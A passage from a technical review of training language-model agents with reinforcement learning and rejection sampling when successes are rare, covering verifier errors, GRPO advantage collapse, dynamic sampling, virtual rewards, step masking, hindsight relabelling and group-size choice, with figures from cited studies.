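But the same calculation shows that we can learn little about rare successes from this experiment. If every attempt in a group fails, inversion turns all the zeros into ones and the advantages remain zero. This kind of error can never produce a lone false positive among failures, which is the main danger when p is 1%. Plesner and colleagues also inverted the results of individual attempts, which can produce one. With 10% of individual results inverted, the model's best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole-group errors at the same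 rate and 90.0 for correct results. They did only two runs with individual errors, and the model scored 49 before any training, so its successes were not rare.

These errors also changed at random each time the model returned to a problem, so no particular wrong answer was rewarded reliably. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests lasting errors by replacing correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most combinations of model and subject did about as well as with correct answers. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

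Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some earlier reports of training tolerating very high error rates were mistaken. They rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed these, accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the training answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Several versions of GRPO modified to cope with such errors did no better than the ordinary version. A model trained only on wrong answers was more accurate at the first attempt than the untrained model, but its pass@k for larger k was up to 6.1% lower.

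They also examined human errors, which appeared in 372 of a sample of 600 tasks that asked for a database query. Models trained on the uncorrected tasks were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on corrected ones. Across the studies, a few wrong answers do little harm, and the results differ mainly at high error rates.

Where no test suite exists, the verifier is often another model. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 87.1, while a 4-billion-parameter judge gave 70.4. Yang and colleagues had better results with a small judge after training it on 12,500 web trajectories labelled by GPT-4.1. The judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new trajectories. The agent trained with it succeeded on 68.3% of test tasks, compared with 68.4% for an agent trained with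 GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so the judge's agreement with it is not a measure of accuracy.

That agent already succeeded on 52% of the test tasks before reinforcement learning. At that success rate, if a judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures, about 91% of the attempts it accepts are valid. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% would be. The web experiment shows that a judge with this level of agreement can work when successes are common, but it gives little reason to trust that judge when they are rare.

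A second check can remove many false positives with little extra work, because it only examines attempts that passed the first. If it also accepts 2% of failures, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, the 20 false positives in the opening example fall to fewer than one on average. Gao and colleagues used two checks when collecting demonstrations of tool use. A language model judged each trajectory against a list of criteria, and a program checked that the expected changes had taken place in the simulated apps. The program could catch attempts that ended with a convincing answer but had not made those changes.

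## How reinforcement learning loses its signal when every attempt fails

Even a perfect verifier gives GRPO nothing to learn from when it rejects every attempt at a task. Leaving clipping and penalties aside, a group of n attempts moves the model's parameters in the direction

g = (1/n) · Σ A_i ∇log π(τ_i)

Here τ_i is the i-th trajectory, π(τ_i) is the probability of the tokens the agent wrote in it, and ∇log π(τ_i) is the direction that would most increase that probability. The advantage A_i sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. If every attempt receives the same reward c, the group's mean is c, and the numerator of each advantage is c − c = 0. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then exactly zero, and so is g, whatever the agent did.

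Comparing single steps instead of whole attempts does not help when every attempt fails. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares steps that different attempts took from the same state. It scores each step by the final reward, discounted for the number of steps remaining. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that a final reward of zero remains zero after discounting.

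They also calculate how long an agent might wait for its first success. In their toy model, an agent has a probability ε of getting each of H steps right, so its success rate is ε^H, the same formula as q^T. If it makes K attempts per group, the expected wait is at least 1/(K · ε^H) groups. An agent with a 50% chance at each of 20 steps would need about 131,000 groups of eight on average. If it trains on nothing else, its policy is unchanged after 100,000 failed groups, so the expected wait from that point is just as long.

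### How often a group contains both outcomes

Pu and colleagues call the probability that a group contains at least one success and one failure its *signal coverage*. All n attempts succeed with probability p^n and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

signal coverage = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate p | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 28% | 72% |
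| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% |

Larger groups help a great deal when the success rate is 5%, but at 0.1% even a group of 128 attempts usually contains no successes. With groups of eight, fewer than half are expected to contain a success when the success rate is below about 8.3%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives a similar threshold and reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of its training runs.

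The formula applies to one task at a time. If successes are concentrated on some of a benchmark's tasks, as they were for the untrained software agent of Golubev and colleagues, using the average success rate in the formula can make coverage look much better than it is.

### One lucky attempt

When a hard task does produce a signal, usually only one attempt has succeeded. With one success among n attempts, the mean reward is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n, so the success gets an advantage of √(n − 1) and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). A lone success therefore gets +2.65 in a group of 8, +5.57 in a group of 32 and +11.27 in a group of 128. When half the attempts succeed, each success gets only +1.

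The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a lone success has as much weight as all the failures combined, however large the group is. The update therefore strongly reinforces every step in the lucky attempt, including any useless ones. Clipping does not prevent this, because it has no effect on the first update after the attempts.

Some earlier researchers found that the hardest AppWorld tasks made training worse, and left them out. Pu and colleagues suggest that these tasks looked harmful because a group of attempts at one of them usually gives no signal and occasionally gives one dominated by a single attempt, which makes the signal very noisy overall. If so, the same tasks could become useful once the agent makes enough attempts at them.

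Two changes to the formula make the spike smaller. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) explains that Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives nearly unanimous groups more weight than evenly split ones. A lone success among eight attempts then gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The leave-one-out baseline that Liufu and colleagues used gives them +1 and −0.14. Neither change helps when every attempt in a group fails. *Selective Rollout* (2026) states the general rule that any baseline computed from the group itself gives an advantage of zero when all the rewards are equal.

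### Penalties, fixed baselines and critics

The loss of signal is not peculiar to GRPO. The simplest policy-gradient method has no baseline and uses the reward itself as the advantage, so a failed attempt with a reward of zero contributes nothing. The exact gradient, which all these methods try to estimate from samples, also becomes small when successes are rare:

∇p = p · (average of ∇log π over successful attempts)

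At a success rate of one in a thousand, the quantity that the developer wants to estimate is itself close to zero.

Giving failures a reward of −1 does not restore the signal in GRPO, because when every attempt in a group fails, the penalty also lowers the group's mean by 1. *CIGPO* (2026) documents a case on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agent received −2.0 for badly formatted output. By step 200 of GRPO training, every attempt was receiving that penalty, all advantages were zero, and the loss was 0.000.

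Without the group baseline, a penalty does produce an update, and so does any fixed baseline above zero. Both lower the probability of everything the agent tried. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so making failures less likely has to make successes more likely, but the effect is small:

average push from penalising a failure = p/(1 − p) · average push from rewarding a success

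At a success rate of 10%, penalising a failure helps about a ninth as much as rewarding a success. At 0.1%, it helps about a thousandth as much. Nearly all of the update is then noise, because it mostly moves probability from failures the agent has tried to failures it has not.

PPO's second network, called the critic, predicts the reward that an attempt will eventually earn. If the agent has never succeeded at anything, the critic learns to predict zero, and until it does, the advantages reflect only its errors. The critic can be more useful when the agent succeeds at related tasks. For example, if it has learned that attempts often succeed when the agent reproduces the bug, its predicted reward rises when the agent does so in a new attempt. The step that reproduced the bug can then get a positive advantage even if the attempt later fails. The critic can therefore distinguish between failures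 that GRPO treats as identical, but it has to learn to do so from successes on related tasks.

The evidence for using a critic is mixed. Yang, Cai and colleagues trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, using PPO, which has a critic, and GRPO, which does not. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, PPO reached a success rate of 54.4% and GRPO 72.8%. With 7 billion parameters, PPO did better, at 80.4% against 77.6% for GRPO. These figures cover all tasks and do not separate out those on which every attempt failed.

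A policy can also lose its signal after it has started to succeed. *Zero Collapse* (2026) used a toy environment in which each attempt has five steps. With a learned critic and one particular learning rate, all three runs improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there. At a tenth of that rate, learning was slow but no run collapsed within 500 rounds. Simpler methods, with and without a baseline, also collapsed at some learning rates. Apparently, an update that is too large can leave a policy unable to find the rewards it needs to recover.

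### How often this happens in training

The largest set of measurements comes from mathematics. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper at the ICML conference, define the *advantage collapse rate* as the share of groups in which all rewards are practically equal. They trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty, with eight attempts per group. The rate ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. (The paper calls these figures shares of batches, but its formula counts groups.)

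They also compared 245 configurations that differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. The collapse rate over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy (R² = 0.617). According to the fitted line, a run with an early collapse rate of 45% would finish about 5 points less accurate than one with 28%. The rate is therefore a useful early warning, but this correlation does not show how much collapse itself lowers accuracy. A more capable model, for example, has fewer groups in which every attempt fails, but would also reach higher final accuracy for other reasons.

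A high collapse rate does not always mean that successes are scarce. When He and colleagues examined a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, every attempt was wrong in 24.8% of groups and right in 15.2%. No single success rate could produce both figures. A rate of 16% on every problem would produce the all-wrong groups but make eight correct answers in a row almost impossible. The problems must have ranged from very easy to very hard for this model.

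As a policy improves, more of its groups can become all-correct, and these groups also have no variation in reward. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a mathematics run of 16,882 steps and found no variation in reward in 58.8% of them. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone apps, the worst collapse occurred in groups with an average reward close to 1. A developer therefore has to count all-fail groups separately to find out whether a task is too hard.

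Verma describes an extreme case, an early run listed among the book's mathematics experiments, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was so far beyond the base model that every attempt in every group failed, and the model learned nothing from the computing time used. Verma now checks before each run that some attempts succeed and that some groups contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance when to stop if none do.

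A reward of zero can also come from a fault in the setup, even when the model is capable of the task. In Verma's first run on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a 256-token limit cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

A model can keep learning even when most groups of attempts produce no learning signal. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because about 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. In the remaining steps, the average reward was 0.48, and the model was improving steadily.

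Something similar can happen with agents, because what they learn on one task can carry over to others. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,200 software tasks. Before training, the model solved 0.2% of the 1,771 hardest tasks and 0.5% of another 1,087. At those rates, a group of eight attempts would contain a success less than 4% of the time. After training, it solved 6.4% and 10.9%, respectively. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.2% to 15.9%.

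Verma's attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter software agent went worse. It used plain GRPO on about 280 tasks and rewarded the agent only for passing the tests. In nearly every group, all the attempts failed. Within 30 steps the policy's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. This run had neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor an entropy bonus, so the all-fail groups could not have changed the policy. The collapse presumably came from the few groups with both successes and failures, in which one success can dominate the update. After several changes to the method and the reward, a later run stayed stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test and the agent did not learn to fix more bugs. This is one practitioner's account of single runs, so it doesn't establish how often such failures happen.

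### Dynamic sampling

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, introduced a common fix called *dynamic sampling*. After the verifier scores a group, the training program discards the group if all its rewards are equal and samples another task. It repeats this until the batch is full of groups with unequal rewards, so every group in the update contributes a gradient.

In mathematics, He and colleagues found a modest benefit from dynamic sampling. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% on a standard test set after ordinary GRPO and 68.3% with dynamic sampling, which needed 1.8 times as many attempts. Dropping the uninformative groups without replacing them gave 67.1% with no extra attempts. Yang, Cai and colleagues found larger gains for household agents. Dynamic sampling raised success from 72.8% to 84.9% with their smaller model and from 77.6% to 90.4% with their larger one. They put the extra time for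 generating attempts at 10.5 and 43.6 hours respectively.

The amount of sampling needed grows quickly as tasks get harder. The program keeps a group with probability equal to its signal coverage, so it needs on average 1/coverage groups for each one it keeps. In the mathematics experiment it kept 54.4% of the attempts, which matches the 1.8-fold increase in sampling. With groups of eight, it would need 13 groups for each one it kept at a success rate of 1%, and about 125 at 0.1%. *Selective Rollout* points out that dynamic sampling identifies a useless group only after its attempts have finished. The paper's method tries to predict from partly completed attempts which groups will have the same outcome on every attempt, and stops those early. On tasks that take hours this could save a lot of money, but it does not produce any successes.

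Dynamic sampling also changes which tasks the agent learns from. A task with a success rate of 50% is about 13 times as likely to stay in the batch as one with a rate of 1%, and about 125 times as likely as one with a rate of 0.1%. Discarding groups loses no information from the reward, since ordinary GRPO gets no gradient from those groups either. But the replacements come mostly from tasks of medium difficulty, so the hardest tasks make up an even smaller part of the training. Replaying old successes has a similar limit. *ENVS* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that replay cannot create successes for a task that has none.

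### Virtual rewards

He and colleagues propose keeping the unanimous groups. Their method, AVSPO, adds made-up rewards to these groups before calculating each group's mean and standard deviation. These *virtual samples* have no trajectories, so the model does not train on them directly. They only shift the baseline against which the method compares the real attempts.

Suppose all eight attempts fail and the method adds one virtual reward of 0.1. The nine rewards have a mean of 0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.031, so each real attempt gets an advantage of (0 − 0.011)/0.031 = −0.35. The method adds more virtual rewards when the collapse rate is high. At a rate of 40% it would add six, spread between 0.017 and 0.1, and each real attempt would get an advantage of about −0.73. When every attempt succeeds, the virtual rewards are lower than the real ones, so every attempt gets the same positive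 advantage.

The group now has a gradient, but it doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Hou and colleagues describe a group of failed attempts to fix a bug in Dask, a Python library for large computations. One attempt passed all 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the bug. With virtual samples, this attempt would get the same −0.35 as one that never opened the right file, and the update would make its many correct steps less likely.

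Even so, He and colleagues report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with AVSPO on the same mathematics test set, compared with 58.6% with GRPO. Adding virtual samples only to the all-wrong groups gave 63.2%. One possible reason for the gains is that the training problems were of intermediate difficulty. If the model has a reasonable chance of solving a problem, making its wrong answers less likely moves a useful amount of probability to right ones. At a success rate of 0.1%, the factor p/(1 − p) makes that benefit negligible.

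There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. Accuracy ranged from 62.1% to 67.2% depending on how the virtual rewards were chosen. But within a collapsed group, each scheme gives all the real attempts the same advantage, so the choice of scheme affects only the strength of the update. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better step size. The GRPO baseline was also weak. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all six models did worse after GRPO than before any training, and five also did worse after AVSPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 80.2% to 49.8% with GRPO and to 59.3% with AVSPO.

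Giving failed attempts different scores would allow a comparison, but experiments by Yang, Cai and colleagues suggest that the kind of score matters. In groups where every attempt had failed, they assigned scores at random or shuffled them between attempts. Four versions of this test ended with success rates between 74.2% and 83.6%, compared with 86.7% when they left every score at zero. The agent succeeded 92.2% of the time when the scores instead reflected how often each attempt had reached a situation it had not seen before, a crude form of credit for partial progress. These results contradict the suggestion in *CIGPO* that the kind of score may matter less than having enough variation.

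## What rejection sampling keeps and what it discards

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) learns only from successes, so what it can teach depends on which tasks those successes come from. If every task gets the same number of attempts, a task's expected share of the training data is proportional to its success rate. With m tasks,

share of task i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m)

Suppose a developer has 300 tasks in three tiers of difficulty and runs eight attempts at each:

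| Tier (100 tasks each) | Success rate | Trajectories kept | Share of the data | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 480 | 85% | 100 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 80 | 14% | 57 |
| Hard | 0.005 | 4 | 0.7% | 4 |

A third of the attempts are on hard-tier tasks, but they produce less than 1% of the data. About 96 of the hard tier's tasks do not appear in the data, and the other four usually appear once each.

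In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this skew in a widely used set of mathematics solutions made by rejection sampling. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems, but 51.1% of those problems had no correct solution in the set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of all solutions.

### What further rounds change

Developers often repeat the cycle with new attempts from the fine-tuned model. The hard tier's share then depends on whether skills learned on easier tasks carry over to hard ones. Suppose the first round raises the success rate to 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.3 on medium ones. If nothing carries over to the hard tier, the next round keeps 640 easy, 240 medium and 4 hard trajectories, and the hard tier's share falls below 0.5%. If the hard tier's success rate rises to 0.02, the next round keeps 16 trajectories from about 15 hard tasks, which gives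 the model more hard-tier successes to train on before later rounds.

Even if the model does not improve, new attempts occasionally succeed. If each hard task had a true success rate of 0.005, about a third of them would have at least one success after ten rounds, or 80 attempts per task.

In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained it first on GPT-4's successes, which covered about 35% of the training tasks, and then, over several rounds, on its own successes. The model learned to solve about half the tasks that GPT-4 had failed. The rest, around a third of all the training tasks, still had no successful trajectory to train on. Making six attempts per task in each round instead of one raised the success rate on test tasks only from 52.0% to 53.6%.

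### Yields, caps and balancing

A stronger model can supply the attempts, but it may fail often too. Wu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model attempt 5,000 TravelPlanner requests, kept the 1,198 trajectories (24%) that succeeded and followed the required format, and used them to warm-start reinforcement learning. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair bugs they had introduced into open-source Python projects, and it succeeded in 6,457 of 17,906 attempts (36%). The project released a larger collection of about 25,000 trajectories, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of these were failures.

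Yang and colleagues also found that training on trajectories from tasks the model had solved repeatedly made it worse, so they kept at most three trajectories per task, which left 5,016. In the three-tier example, the same cap would reduce the easy tier from 480 trajectories to about 294 and barely change the others. The hard tier would still supply only about 1% of the data, because a cap removes easy successes without adding hard ones.

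Balancing collects more successes on hard tasks by sampling those tasks more often. Tong and colleagues tested two rules on mathematics problems. One continued sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions. The other set a target in proportion to how often the model failed a problem, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest. With about 590,000 solutions in each training set, the second rule raised average accuracy on six tests from 34.3% with ordinary rejection sampling to 38.8% for Mistral-7B, and from 35.2% to 39.7% for Llama 3 8B. For two models already stronger at mathematics, the gain was about one percentage point.

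A model may not learn a hard task from a single success. When Tong and colleagues ensured that ordinary rejection sampling had at least one correct solution for every problem, accuracy on competition mathematics did not improve significantly. If the same is true of agents, the model would learn little about the hard tier from the four hard trajectories in the example.

The main limit on balancing is cost. Tong and colleagues sampled about 150 million solutions, which took 160 GPU-days. Most of their problems were solvable with repeated attempts. The model that wrote the solutions could solve over 90% of a sample of test problems, given somewhat more than 100 attempts at each. Agents' attempts are far more expensive. In the three-tier example, collecting three successes per task would take about 500 attempts for the easy tier, 3,000 for the medium and 60,000 for the hard. At $10.79 per attempt,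 the average in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the hard tier alone would cost about $650,000.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), also on mathematics, avoids further attempts on problems the model has already solved. In one schedule, every problem gets two attempts, unsolved ones get ten more, and those still unsolved get another hundred. This schedule would produce at least one success on about 43 of the 100 hard tasks in the example.

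### Bad steps that stay and good steps that go

RFT treats all the steps in a trajectory alike. Slinko and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the steps in 10,000 SWE-smith trajectories, half of them successful, without showing it the outcomes. It labelled 4.1% of the steps in successful trajectories and 7.1% of those in failed ones as harmful, for example because they introduced a bug.

These figures are probably too low. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. If it was equally accurate on the full set, about 15% of the steps in failed runs were harmful. In their own check of 20 failed runs, the researchers classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. By all these estimates, most of the steps that RFT discards are not mistakes.

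It is less clear whether removing bad steps from successful runs helps. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of over two points from excluding steps in expert demonstrations that had triggered error messages, such as calls with invalid arguments. Slinko and colleagues had already excluded harmful steps from failed runs. When they also excluded them from successful runs, their model's score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. The different ways of identifying bad steps may explain the different results. An error message is good evidence that a command was faulty. Slinko and colleagues used Claude, which compared each step with the shortest solution it could construct and so may have flagged useful exploration.

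Failed runs may also contain lessons that successful ones lack. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, warns that keeping only successes can remove the steps an agent needs to learn diagnosis and recovery. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, found modest support for this. They trained models on about 2,300 trajectories, either all successful or a mix of successes and failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% when trained on the mix and 10.1% when trained only on successes. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 18.0% and 15.7%, respectively. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each gap amounts to two tasks.

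*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares ways to filter training trajectories for agents that fine-tune other models. Selecting trajectories only by the agent's behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting only by outcome. However, the outcome filter improved results in eight of twelve settings, one more than the behaviour filter.

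On WebShop, Lan and colleagues got a success rate of 46.4% by training only on GPT-4's successful runs, compared with 37.2% by training on all its runs. With a quarter of the data, the two methods did equally well. Failed runs can add harder tasks and examples of recovery, but they also add mistakes for the model to copy, and the balance seems to differ between datasets.

Penalising entire failed trajectories does not solve this problem. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model to make failed trajectories less likely, it scored 9.0%, compared with 15.7% when it imitated the same trajectories. They attribute the lower score to the penalty discouraging the many correct steps in those trajectories.

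### Masking harmful steps

It is possible to learn from a failed run even if no attempt at the task has ever succeeded. One way is to *mask* the harmful steps, which means leaving them out of the training loss. For one trajectory, the loss is

loss = −Σ_t w_t · log π(a_t | everything before step t)

Here a_t is what the agent wrote at step t. The weight w_t is 0 if a judge model marked the step as harmful and 1 otherwise. A masked step (one with weight 0) stays in the context of later steps, so the model can learn how the agent recovered without learning to repeat the mistake. APOLLO, Fu and colleagues' system, also masks bad actions.

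Slinko and colleagues compared several training sets on SWE-bench Verified, using a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs (RFT) | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, only the failures masked | 32.2% |

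Training on failures alone produced most of the improvement that RFT did. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a June 2026 article about the experiments, explains that the failed runs came from a stronger model, so the model trained on them still picked up the stronger model's ways of reasoning and using tools. A model trained on its own failures would lack this benefit, because it already reasons and uses tools that way. The results show that a stronger model's failures are useful, but not that a model can improve much by imitating the better parts of its own failed runs.

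The advantage of masking over RFT was also small, at 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). Both methods solved 45.8% of issues at least once in seven runs, so there is no sign that masked failures increased the number of issues the model could solve.

JetBrains Research notes that a lenient judge leaves mistakes in the training data, while a strict one removes too many useful steps. Labelling is cheap, at $660 for 5,000 trajectories.

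### Relabelling a failure with the goal it reached

Another way to use a failed run is to change the task description so that the run counts as a success. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this idea to robotics in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). If a robot arm pushes an object to the wrong place, the attempt is still an example of how to push it there. For a language-model agent, a travel plan that exceeds a $2,000 budget might be a correct answer to the same request with a budget of $2,500.

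Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applied the idea to agents that browse websites and call software tools. The procedure has four stages:

1. A classifier identifies the type of failure and discards runs with serious faults, such as invented observations.
2. The program lists what the agent actually found or achieved, using only what the environment returned.
3. One language model writes a new request that the run would satisfy, and a different model checks it. If either model's confidence is too low, the first tries again, up to three times in all.
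4. The program pairs the new request with the original trajectory and adds them to the training data.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. The procedure produced 2,144 relabelled examples for $2.98. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 26.5% on the test tasks when trained on these examples and the successes, compared with 17.8% when trained on the successes alone. Training on the 3,000 failures with their original requests gave only 13.9%, so the gain did not come simply from having more runs.

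The new requests have no test suite, so their quality depends on the two models that wrote and checked them. Human reviewers checked a sample of the accepted examples and judged 97.1% valid. When Ding removed the confidence threshold, 15% of the examples were invalid and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

The main weakness of relabelling is that it produces no successes at the original task. An agent that always exceeds tight budgets would get more examples of plans that meet looser ones, but none that meet a tight one. Any improvement on the original task has to come from skills it shares with the relabelled one. Some failures also achieve little that is worth relabelling. In Ding's experiments on WebArena, runs that stopped before finishing gave a gain of 11.0 points, while runs that failed because of tool errors gave 2.0. A patch that repairs nothing might be similarly unhelpful.

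Repeating the procedure helped less each time. Two further rounds of collecting and relabelling failures raised the success rate from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures that passed the checks fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. Ding's explanation is that a better model's remaining failures are harder to relabel. Relabelling in principle requires no successes, but these experiments included 500, so they do not show how well it would work without any.

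### Continuing from an expert's failed attempt

Other methods restart a failed run partway through and check whether the agent can finish it. They can use tasks that no attempt has solved from the beginning, but they still need some restarted attempts to succeed.

Lan and colleagues restarted runs that a stronger model, GPT-4, had failed. In WebShop, their own agent often bought an unsuitable product from the first page of results instead of clicking "Next". GPT-4 sometimes clicked "Next" and then failed for another reason, so those failed runs contained an action that the agent needed to learn.

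The method selects five evenly spaced points in each of GPT-4's runs, restores the shop to its state at each point, and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent succeeds, GPT-4's actions up to that point and the agent's own actions together form a complete solution. When the agent succeeds from several points, the method chooses the solution with the fewest actions by GPT-4.

The restarts also help locate mistakes. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, GPT-4 probably made a mistake in between. If the agent succeeds again from a later point, GPT-4 must have recovered. The method trains the agent on the recovery but not on the mistake.

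With six attempts per task in each round, this method had a success rate of 58.4%, compared with 53.6% for RFT. When Lan and colleagues added runs by the weaker GPT-3.5, the rate was 62.0%, but that version also used eleven attempts per task. In ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments and has longer tasks, the method scored 68.5% and RFT scored 62.5%.

The method is hard to use more widely mainly because it has to restore the environment to an earlier state. This is easy in a simulated shop, but usually impossible on a live website or after an agent has sent an email. The agent also has to succeed from at least one of the chosen points. A single failed attempt from a given point may be bad luck, so the method can mistake a useful action for a harmful one.

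### Preference pairs at critical steps

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) restarts the agent's own failed runs. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them and the original action from 0 to 1. If the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65, the method substitutes the alternative and lets the agent finish the task by itself. It keeps the alternative only if the final answer is correct.

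The result is a *preference pair*: a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻ in the same situation s. The method trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)) ] )

Here π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before the update, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy. The loss falls as the better action becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The comparison covers a single step, so the loss doesn't penalise the rest of the failed run.

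Training on only 671 pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 49.5% on 103 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web search and several steps of reasoning. RFT on the model's own successes gave 34.9%, one question fewer than before training. When Li and colleagues relied on Claude's scores alone, without checking the final answers, they had 4,126 pairs but reached only 43.6%. Pairs made entirely from the agent's own actions, without the stronger model's suggestions, gave 42.7%. On the twelve hardest questions, the method raised the score from 8.3% to 16.7%, a difference of one question.

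The method works only if correcting one action is enough for the agent to succeed. In the earlier example of an undocumented software setting, a run restarted with the right setting would succeed 37% of the time. If the task depended on two such settings, a run restarted with only one of them supplied would succeed about 0.4% of the time, and the method would need around 270 restarts on average to produce one pair. Rahman and colleagues found that many failed runs have no single decisive mistake. Such runs would be difficult to correct in this way.

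## Sampling more attempts and exploring more widely

The argument that outcome-only training stalls on hard tasks also depends on the assumption that developers cannot run enough attempts to find successes. The best evidence against this assumption comes from CANOPY, the protocol Pu and colleagues used to train agents on AppWorld. They argue that earlier researchers sampled too few attempts per task, let the policy narrow during training, and mistook the resulting plateau for a limit of outcome rewards.

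AppWorld simulates nine apps and about 100 users, and the agent's Python code can call 457 functions to read or change the apps' data. When the agent finishes, unit tests check the final state of the data. The benchmark has 735 tasks: 90 for training, 60 for development, 168 in a test set called Test-Normal and 417 in another called Test-Challenge, which includes apps that never appear in training.

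Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on the 90 training tasks without a warm start. In each of 90 steps, the model made 32 attempts at every task and received an outcome reward only for passing all the tests. With up to 100 turns per attempt, the success rate rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on Test-Normal and from 19.7% to 66.1% on Test-Challenge. With the 50-turn limit used in training, the rate on Test-Normal rose from 22.8% to 79.5%.

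A similar protocol raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%, using 5,639 training tasks from software projects outside the benchmark. This run is a less strict test of outcome-only training because attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch earned −0.2 instead of 0. A group with no successes could therefore still have unequal rewards and produce a gradient.

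### Choosing the size of a group

Pu and colleagues choose the group size from a pilot run, in which the untrained model attempts the hardest tasks. If p_min is its success rate on them and τ is the desired signal coverage, the group needs at least

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p_min)

attempts. The rule assumes that successes are rare enough for almost every group with a success to contain a failure too. The table shows the group size for 80% coverage, and what one such group would cost at $10.79 per attempt, the average in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench:

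| Success rate on the hardest tasks | Attempts per group | Cost of one group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | $345 |
| 1% | 161 | $1,737 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | $17,361 |

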